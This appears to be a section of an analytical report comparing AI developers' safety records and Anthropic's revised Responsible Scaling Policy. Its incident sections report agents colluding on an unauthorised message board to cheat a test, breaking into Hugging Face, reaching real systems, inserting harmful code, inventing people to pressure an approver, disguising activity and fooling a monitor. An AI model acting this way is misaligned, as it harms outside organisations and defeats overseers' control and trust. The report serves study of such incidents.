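The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release and whether staff can safely report problems. A panel of seven academics and policy experts graded the companies in six areas against absolute standards, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area grades, on a scale where F is 0, C is 2 and A is 4.

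| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
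| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The gap in safety between the third- and fourth-ranked developers is slightly larger than the gap between the first and third. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their models for dangerous abilities, bring in outside testers and publish safety frameworks. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have not published a safety framework. xAI has one, but it does not link dangerous test results to decisions about release.

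The scores can't be used in the risk formula. Anthropic scores eight times as high as Mistral, but that does not make Mistral eight times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

The gap between first and last place also matters less to the keep-pace argument than it seems to, because if Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be much more likely than Mistral to replace it at the front. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score close together, and going by the letter grades, governance and information sharing account for more than half of Anthropic's lead over the other two. All three get the same grade for risk assessment. In existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people, they get D+, D+ and D. The Future of Life Institute adds that for the largest risks, the differences between companies' products are marginal.

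The index also partly measures openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether a company answered the institute's survey. Four of the nine companies did not answer it. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to take official statements as true. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish anything about it.

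A newer rating avoids this problem by testing the models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, published on 1 December, that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when a user tries to trick them. The index is useful to a business choosing a chatbot, but it reveals little about how a company contains an unreleased model, or what an agent might do while carrying out a task that nobody meant to be harmful.

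### Grok 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, then one of the most capable models in the world, without a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a new model for dangerous abilities and what it found. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published a card about six weeks after the release. Before then, Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, had said that the company did test Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. If so, xAI was more careful than it looked, but nobody outside the company could check the results while the public was already using the model.

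In October 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese company that the Future of Life Institute does not grade, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This unusual precaution measurably reduced the model's hacking ability, so Moonshot gave up some performance for safety.

Removing the material makes particular sense for a company that publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as Moonshot did in November. Anyone can run the published model on their own computers, without the filters that Anthropic or OpenAI can put around a service they control. But users can also train the model further, which might restore some of what Moonshot removed. A critic could reasonably call it careless to publish the weights at all.

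These two cases count against the idea that a company's caution depends on its nationality, though they can't establish how careful American and Chinese companies are on average. The index's three failing grades also count against it, since they went to one American, one Chinese and one European company. Comparing the countries is also difficult because Chinese companies must follow binding rules, including security assessments before release, while American companies make more voluntary promises. But according to the Future of Life Institute, China has no binding national rules on the most extreme risks from advanced AI.

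### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the system accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face had contained it.

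OpenAI then let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, work at its offices for six days. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a cybersecurity test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test was scored. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). An unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%.

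The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions that matter for comparing developers, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the planned repairs are adequate. Nearly all of their data came from one week in July. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

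OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude had been told it had no internet connection, but Anthropic and a contractor had left one open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, harmful software that Claude had published ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing the report, and neither had noticed anything.

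Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. It changed its mind in September, after studying them more closely and discovering a fourth incident from January. It now thinks its models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and were reckless in pursuing their task. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software, worried Anthropic most. When researchers replayed parts of that run and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release gave no warning of a problem this serious.

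The July report had compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI, partly on the ground that Anthropic's incidents were mostly operational. A company that voluntarily discloses its problems may still understate them in its first account.

### Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same test

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, allows a more direct comparison because its results did not depend on what the companies chose to publish. AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge in 122 runs in total, with internet access and with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the task, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no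 resulting harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the 17 actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). Sol's two actions occurred in one of its 35 runs (3%). If the two models were equally prone to such behaviour, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not entirely independent because one agent left instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that the agent could see no legitimate way to solve them.

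The other five models took no unauthorised actions in 44 runs. This could reflect better training, but a less capable model might also be unable to carry out such a plan, so a clean record does not always mean that the developer was careful.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

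### Ratings and accidents

Judged by these incidents alone, the ratings look worse than useless, because all of the attacks came from models made by Anthropic and OpenAI, which rank first and second, and none from the companies with failing grades. The panel graded only evidence from before July, so its grades were in effect a forecast, and they did not predict which companies' agents would make the news that summer.

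But companies that look harder for accidents also find more of them. Suppose a careful company has four serious incidents in a year and finds them all, while a careless one has 20 and finds two. If both publish what they find, the careful company will appear to have had twice as many incidents, when it actually had a fifth as many. Anthropic's incidents would probably have stayed unknown if it had not searched for them, since the victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed them. Its first search missed the fourth incident because it left out some of the runs with internet access. A second search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. There is no way to know what a similar search at xAI or DeepSeek would find.

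How companies use their models also matters, because a developer that runs more cybersecurity tests with more capable agents has more opportunities for accidents.

The index's low grades fit the record better for consumer products. The reviewers failed xAI on current harms partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors, so those reports are hardly independent support for the ratings.

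The incidents also don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI is more careful. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown security flaw, and hundreds of them worked together. In Anthropic's tests, Claude went through a connection that people had left open, worked alone and did not try to hide what it had done. OpenAI's case looks worse in this comparison, but in AISI's test the same month, one agent disguised its earlier activity when challenged, and another invited other agents to cooperate. Most of the misconduct in that test came from Anthropic's model.

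Models from the same company can also differ greatly. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. How dangerous Anthropic is may therefore change every few months, while its overall grade in the index has stayed at C+.

The comparison would be fairer if outside investigators had the same access to every company. The Decoder lists what METR thinks investigators need, including full transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models and search the training data. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the company's own incidents for at least eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and to let employees share confidential information. However, OpenAI went first, which may have made it easier for Anthropic to agree.

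### If anyone builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a research institute that has long studied AI risk, think differences between developers hardly matter. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers do not write a system's goals into it. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system does well in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. They compare this to human evolution. People evolved a taste for sugar because it supplies energy, but they now buy sweeteners that supply none. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers would have to get a superintelligence right on the first attempt, since one with the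 wrong goals would not let anybody correct it.

If they are right, developers are as interchangeable as tons of carbon, but adding up their pledges still makes no sense. One developer is enough to cause the disaster, so if nine out of ten stop, the world gains only the time the tenth needs to finish. The argument for keeping pace also fails. Suppose careful developer C has a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe and reckless developer R has a 99% chance. If C races and raises its chance of being first by 50 percentage points at R's expense, the total risk falls by only two points. C's racing may well cancel that benefit by bringing the disaster sooner.

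Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to present methods. They allow that a builder with a much better understanding of AI could succeed, but say no existing company is close to that understanding. Amodei holds that the risk depends heavily on how people build AI, and he disagrees with them mostly about how much the existing differences in care between developers can affect it.

An Anthropic experiment supports him. Developers train agents in thousands of practice environments, and some of these have flaws that let a model score well by cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 real environments with such flaws. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and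 several of Anthropic's public models behaved better in the cybersecurity simulations.

So the choice of training environments can make a large difference, at least in simulation. But the experiment exaggerates the contrast between real companies, since all 80 environments were open to cheating. Anthropic had found problems in just over 10% of its normal environments when it checked them in April, and even a careless developer would probably have many sound ones. Anthropic was also testing an explanation that reflects well on its own quality control.

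The same report shows how speed can undermine care. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings. Some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month to repair the system. It seems to have lost some safety unintentionally because the work grew too quickly, whereas a team in the race models gives up safety deliberately because a rival is close.

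Other evidence from the summer fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view that nobody understands these systems well enough. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence. One of its new monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident in a later test because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that even the three best companies have "no explicit safety strategy" for systems that match or exceed human abilities.

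However, the models behaved differently from the superintelligence in the book. They broke rules to finish a task people had given them, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond that task. One model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, though it carried on in most repeats.

The fall in the rate of harmful behaviour from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's newer models is a real improvement if people can repair the damage from each failure and learn from it. It matters less if one failure is enough to end the world and the models have many opportunities to fail. Over ten independent opportunities, a model that acts harmfully 30% of the time has a 97% chance of doing so at least once, compared with almost 100% for a model at 80%. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour in real situations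 may be better or worse.

The evidence supports Amodei's claim for present systems. Developers' choices affect how often a model misbehaves, so anyone worried about accidents in the next year or two has reason to want careful developers. The evidence doesn't show that any company's care would be enough to make a superintelligence safe, and tests on weaker systems may never show that.

### Accidents and intentions

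A developer can also do harm with a system that works as intended. Anthropic lost a contract because it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. It objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers still criticised Anthropic's military work, which includes a reported link to a strike on an Iranian school. The institute also reports that xAI has committed to military use "without ideological constraints" and that Mistral disclaims responsibility for how its defence customers use its systems.

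The index counts military use as one of nine indicators of current harms, alongside tests of how well models refuse dangerous requests. A company that tests thoroughly but has alarming customers could get the same grade as a careless company with harmless customers. These are different dangers for the keep-pace argument. Outside testers can estimate how often a model disobeys its instructions, but they can't predict what its owners will want in five years, which a new chief executive or a government order could suddenly change.

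Governance may be the best available evidence about intentions, because it shows who could stop a company's leaders from misusing a system. The reviewers were not reassured, because OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes.

A developer's intentions matter less the more likely it is to lose control of its system. Suppose two developers each have a 20% chance of losing control. If they keep control, one has a 2% chance of using the system disastrously and the other has a 30% chance. The total risk of disaster is about 22% for the first and 44% for the second, so it matters a great deal who wins. If each instead has a 95% chance of losing control, the totals are about 95% and 96.5%. The reason to prefer a well-meaning winner is therefore weak for somebody who agrees with Yudkowsky and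 Soares that loss of control is very likely, and strong for somebody who expects the technical problems to be solved.

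## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from a promise to pause to conditions on rivals

A developer can try to reassure people about its intentions by committing to what it will do when its systems become dangerous. Anthropic did so in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for training and releasing models. The company promised to stop building more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise, partly because it thought that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe. Its new commitments to delay a model depend on what its rivals do, so they show how one company turned the argument for keeping pace into rules.

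### The promise and its exceptions

The first version of the policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched dangerous abilities with required safeguards. For example, a model that could help someone make biological weapons needed filters to block dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of its weights. If Anthropic's progress outran its ability to comply with these requirements, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that the commitment covered both developing and releasing models.

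Anthropic did not make this promise conditional on its rivals doing the same, but it did allow an exception. The 2023 text let it loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely, but only after consulting governments. In October 2024, thirteen months later, Anthropic added a footnote with a broader exception that covered ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

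The policy did change how the company worked. Anthropic (2026) says it led staff to develop better filters against biological and chemical weapons, which the company began using with the other ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. After the first year, Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance and admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some standard techniques out of others. These lapses were small, but they counted as failures only because the policy had set written rules.

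Anthropic also relaxed some of the rules. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it began using the ASL-3 safeguards, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Each change may have been reasonable, but the strength of the promise to pause depended on thresholds that Anthropic itself was rewriting.

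### Why Anthropic dropped it

By early 2026, keeping its promise to pause might soon have become expensive for Anthropic. On 10 February, the company judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests gave ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The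 research organisation RAND, for example, considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model from top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it the evidence to win over rivals and governments. This mostly didn't happen, and Anthropic complained that ambiguous test results don't persuade anyone else. Ambiguity alone would be a strange reason to give up a pause, because a cautious company that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold can act as if it has, as Anthropic says it did.

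The problem of safeguards that no company can provide alone is harder to dismiss. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop indefinitely. It could have avoided this by defining the higher safety levels so they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds the substitution argument. The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did, whereas the new one starts from the total risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The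 policy still contained this concession in July.

Anthropic claims only that pausing alone "could" make the world less safe. If the risk of catastrophe were 10% with Anthropic first and 15% with a rival first, a pause would increase the risk only if rivals gained more than two-thirds of the chance of being first that Anthropic gave up. The policy gives no figures for the difference in risk or the share rivals would gain.

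The claim about setting the pace also depends on the developers with the weakest protections being near the front. At present, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whose safety grades are close to Anthropic's, would be more likely to take Anthropic's place. The claim would become more accurate if a developer with poor safeguards caught up.

The 2024 footnote already covered that case by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards once a rival passed a threshold without them. The rewrite mostly changed what happens when nobody can tell who is dangerous. Anthropic previously had to stop unless it could point to a reckless rival and explain itself in public, but now it may continue unless one of a few listed situations applies.

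### The three scenarios

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes these situations in an appendix on competitors. This version took effect on 8 July and was still current in November, but the descriptions have not changed since February. Two of the situations concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What has to be true | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it must do | Limits |
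|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently build one, and no competitor will have one soon | Clear evidence about every competitor | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant |
| Careful rivals | All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence about all of them | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does | Anthropic judges their protection by its own best efforts |
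| Better measure | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about that safeguard | Make a significant effort to match it | No delay required |

Anthropic recommends that developers of highly capable models make a "strong argument" that risk is contained. A developer should be able to show that nobody, including the most capable states and its own employees and chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. It should also show that the model has no dangerous goals, or is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own, and should allow for the possibility that the model has tampered with the evidence.

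If Anthropic had a clear lead, it would have demanding work to do, but only as much time to do it as its lead allowed. Suppose it is six months ahead and regards a lead of less than two months as insignificant. If it stops and its nearest rival carries on at the same speed, the duty to delay lapses after four months, even if containing the risk would take a year. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model is in much the same position, since the size of its lead limits the precautions it can take and still win.

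The rule for careful rivals could apply for longer, because it doesn't require anyone to be ahead. It also gives rivals a modest reason to be careful and to prove it, since the proof would oblige Anthropic to match them. The rule for a better measure is the easiest to trigger, because it needs only one good example. But a measure that Google can afford because it makes its own chips might not count if it would cost Anthropic much more.

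### One careless rival

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to build highly capable models at the same time. One rival can show that it has contained the risk, and the other hardly tries. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all its rivals are careful. It may have to try to copy the careful rival's best safeguards, but none of the three situations requires it to delay.

If the careless rival dropped out, Anthropic would have to delay until it was at least as well protected as the remaining rival. One careless company can release Anthropic from its duty to match the other companies' protections, much as one missing ratification keeps the nuclear test ban from taking effect. The list of companies that can do this isn't fixed, because it includes any competitor that will soon have a highly capable model.

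Missing evidence also leaves Anthropic free to continue. The company has to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Anthropic warns that it will often have too little information to tell whether a situation applies, and will have to use its judgment. A more cautious rule would require Anthropic to delay unless it had strong evidence that a close rival was careless.

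This gap is unfortunate because the keep-pace argument is most tempting, and racing can do the most damage, in close races with a careless competitor. In the earlier example with careful developer C and reckless developer R, C should keep racing if the race adds nine percentage points to both developers' risks, and pause if it adds eleven. Anthropic's appendix has no rule for telling these cases apart.

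Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. Readers noticed that version 3.0 did not make this clear, so Anthropic added it in April. In July the company went a bit further, writing that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In November it delayed its newest model by six weeks to work on security (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

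These statements carry some weight, though less than the November delay. But outsiders can't check whether the company has strongly considered a pause, so they could hardly catch it breaking that undertaking. They could more easily have caught it breaking the old promise, which made that promise useful to them.

### Cheap or matched

The two rules that can require a delay bind Anthropic when no rival is close behind, so that it would lose little by waiting, or when its rivals already match its precautions. A player in the €120 climate game who made a similarly cautious pledge would promise to pay €20 if the other five were clearly going to pay, or if paying would still leave that player the richest, and would otherwise promise only to consider paying.

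Countries make similar pledges. Before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, the European Union promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020 whatever others did, and by 30% if other countries made comparable efforts. It kept the 20% target and never raised it to 30%.

Anthropic also has a minimum of this kind. Whatever its rivals do, it plans to keep or improve its existing safeguards, record and analyse everything important that happens in its AI development, and publish risk reports every three to six months. It also sets public goals, which it grades but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic can do most of this while it continues to build models, which makes it much easier for a company worried about falling behind to promise than a delay.

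A conditional pledge makes more sense for AI than for carbon, because a careful developer that pauses alone may increase the danger. But the developer shouldn't count such a pledge as restraint, because the pledge doesn't slow anything down until its conditions are met.

### Have Anthropic's models crossed the threshold?

The rules on delay matter only once somebody has, or is about to build, a highly capable model, and Anthropic has changed its definition of that threshold twice since February. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in AI's overall abilities, not researchers' productivity, because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

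Since July, a developer reaches the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the overall rate of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with AI doing the research. In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year brings two ninefold gains, for a total gain of 81-fold.

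To cross the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and also twice as fast as it has ever been over at least three generations of models without such help. Suppose that progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold gain because the easy discoveries were used up, but AI systems doing research keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, since two threefold gains make a ninefold gain, but the company has not crossed the threshold, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that progress of this kind would probably continue at the same speed instead of accelerating. That is a fair point about runaway progress, but a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research without triggering the rules.

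A week after Anthropic adopted this definition, its models may already have met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of the Risk Report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

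On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its share sale, it said that the company had met the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or when they would arrive, and said it was still evaluating the implications.

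If one of those models is imminent, the first half of the clear-lead condition is met. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon, which would be very hard to get while OpenAI follows so closely. It would be equally hard to show that every close rival has contained the risk. So the first time the rules on delay might have applied, probably neither condition was met. A week later, critics accused Anthropic of racing recklessly towards AI that can build its own successors, in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

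### Rules for arguing that others are worse

Anthropic may want to continue even though the whole industry's systems pose a high risk, arguing that other developers' systems make much of that risk unavoidable. It calls this argument marginal risk analysis and has set conditions for using it. Anthropic must publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the report.

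Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. This is a good rule, because people who use the substitution argument often talk only about the difference they make.

The conditions require much more evidence than the company at Rocky Hill offered for its claims about foreign coal. But Anthropic could meet all of them without estimating the most important figure, leakage, which is how much rivals would speed up, slow down or take over if Anthropic stopped. A comparison of safeguards shows how dangerous a replacement might be, not how much of Anthropic's work would be replaced.

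Each company's marginal risk can also be close to zero even when the total risk is large. Suppose five companies each release a model that could help a terrorist make a weapon, and the terrorist needs only one of them. The chance of an attack is 10% if any of the models is available and zero otherwise. If one company withdraws its model, the chance is still 10%, so each company can truthfully report that it adds no risk, although the five together created all of it.

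The trust's approval is a check on this kind of reasoning, but perhaps not a strong one. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also describes it as a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

The frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published after Anthropic's first policy also take less careful rivals into account. Both companies revise their frameworks from time to time, and the clauses described here are from 2025.

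OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

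Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It describes AI safety as a global public good and says some precautions are worth much less to society unless every relevant developer takes them. It therefore presents these precautions as recommendations to the industry, and warns that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar. It doesn't specify how many others, or what would count as similar.

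OpenAI's clause is the most precise of the three about when a company may become less careful. It also depends on what a rival has already done, whereas Anthropic's 2024 footnote let Anthropic act when a rival was merely about to pass a threshold. But staying more protective than the worst developer is a low standard if that developer has almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk may not help either, because once one dangerous system is available to everybody, a second may add very little risk.

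Anthropic's present policy promises the highest safeguards only under certain conditions, so it doesn't need a clause for lowering them in this way. If one company in the industry is reckless, all three developers could, without breaking any rule, end up with weaker safeguards than they think the technology needs.

### If every developer has such a clause

These clauses are easiest to defend if only the careful developer has such a clause and it judges its rivals correctly. But each company knows all its own precautions and only some of its rivals', so it is likely to overestimate how careful it is compared with them.

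Suppose two companies both have safeguards worth 8 on a scale of 10, but each underrates the other's by two points. Each sees a rival at 6, and a rule like OpenAI's lets it lower its own safeguards to any level above that, so both go down to 7. Each then sees a rival at 5 and drops to 6. After four rounds both are at 4, and each has believed all along that it was the more careful of the two. With accurate information, neither would have lowered its safeguards, because neither would have seen a less careful rival. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts rigorously is therefore much more important than its promise to stay more careful than the least careful developer.

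Anthropic's rule about careful rivals fails in a different way, because it binds a developer only if that developer recognises that every competitor is careful. Suppose five developers are at the frontier and all have contained the risk. If each has an 80% chance of recognising this in any one of the others, it has only a 41% chance of recognising it in all four. If all five had the same rule and judged independently, the chance that all of them would be bound is about 1%. Real companies would share some of their evidence, which would make them more likely to agree. Even so, five careful developers who made this promise could easily end up racing each other.

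Competition makes the evidence harder to share. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to unpublished data in the autumn of 2026, then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This is a sensible precaution in a race, but if Anthropic's rivals had the same rule about careful competitors, they would need much the same information before the rule obliged them to match Anthropic.

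METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, which suggests a way around the problem. An outside reviewer could inspect every developer in confidence and then tell them all which ones had made a strong argument. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. The conditional promises could then work much better, since developers would no longer be judging their rivals.

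### Was it ever a promise?

Critics of the change have been as angry about trust as about safety. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter replied that in almost every conversation they recalled about the policy, Anthropic's employees had called it an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed clear and consistent. Another commenter disagreed about Karnofsky, pointing out that he had written a report recommending "if-then commitments", under which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous capability.

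Anthropic's defenders can correctly reply that it never gave up the right to change the policy. Anthropic warned in footnotes to earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a company that benefits when people think its commitments are binding has some duty to correct that impression, and by the commenter's account, Anthropic's employees encouraged it.

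In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises the change but credits Anthropic for its candour. He thinks the company has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable. But if Anthropic was never going to keep the promise, he would rather it broke the promise openly now than silently later, and he particularly dislikes a company changing its rules just before a release.

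Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that Anthropic seemed to be moving into triage because methods for assessing and limiting risk were not keeping up with the technology. He liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic found the old thresholds ambiguous, but it still had to decide whether a model had crossed them. Reports every few months can describe a steadily worsening situation without requiring anyone to stop.

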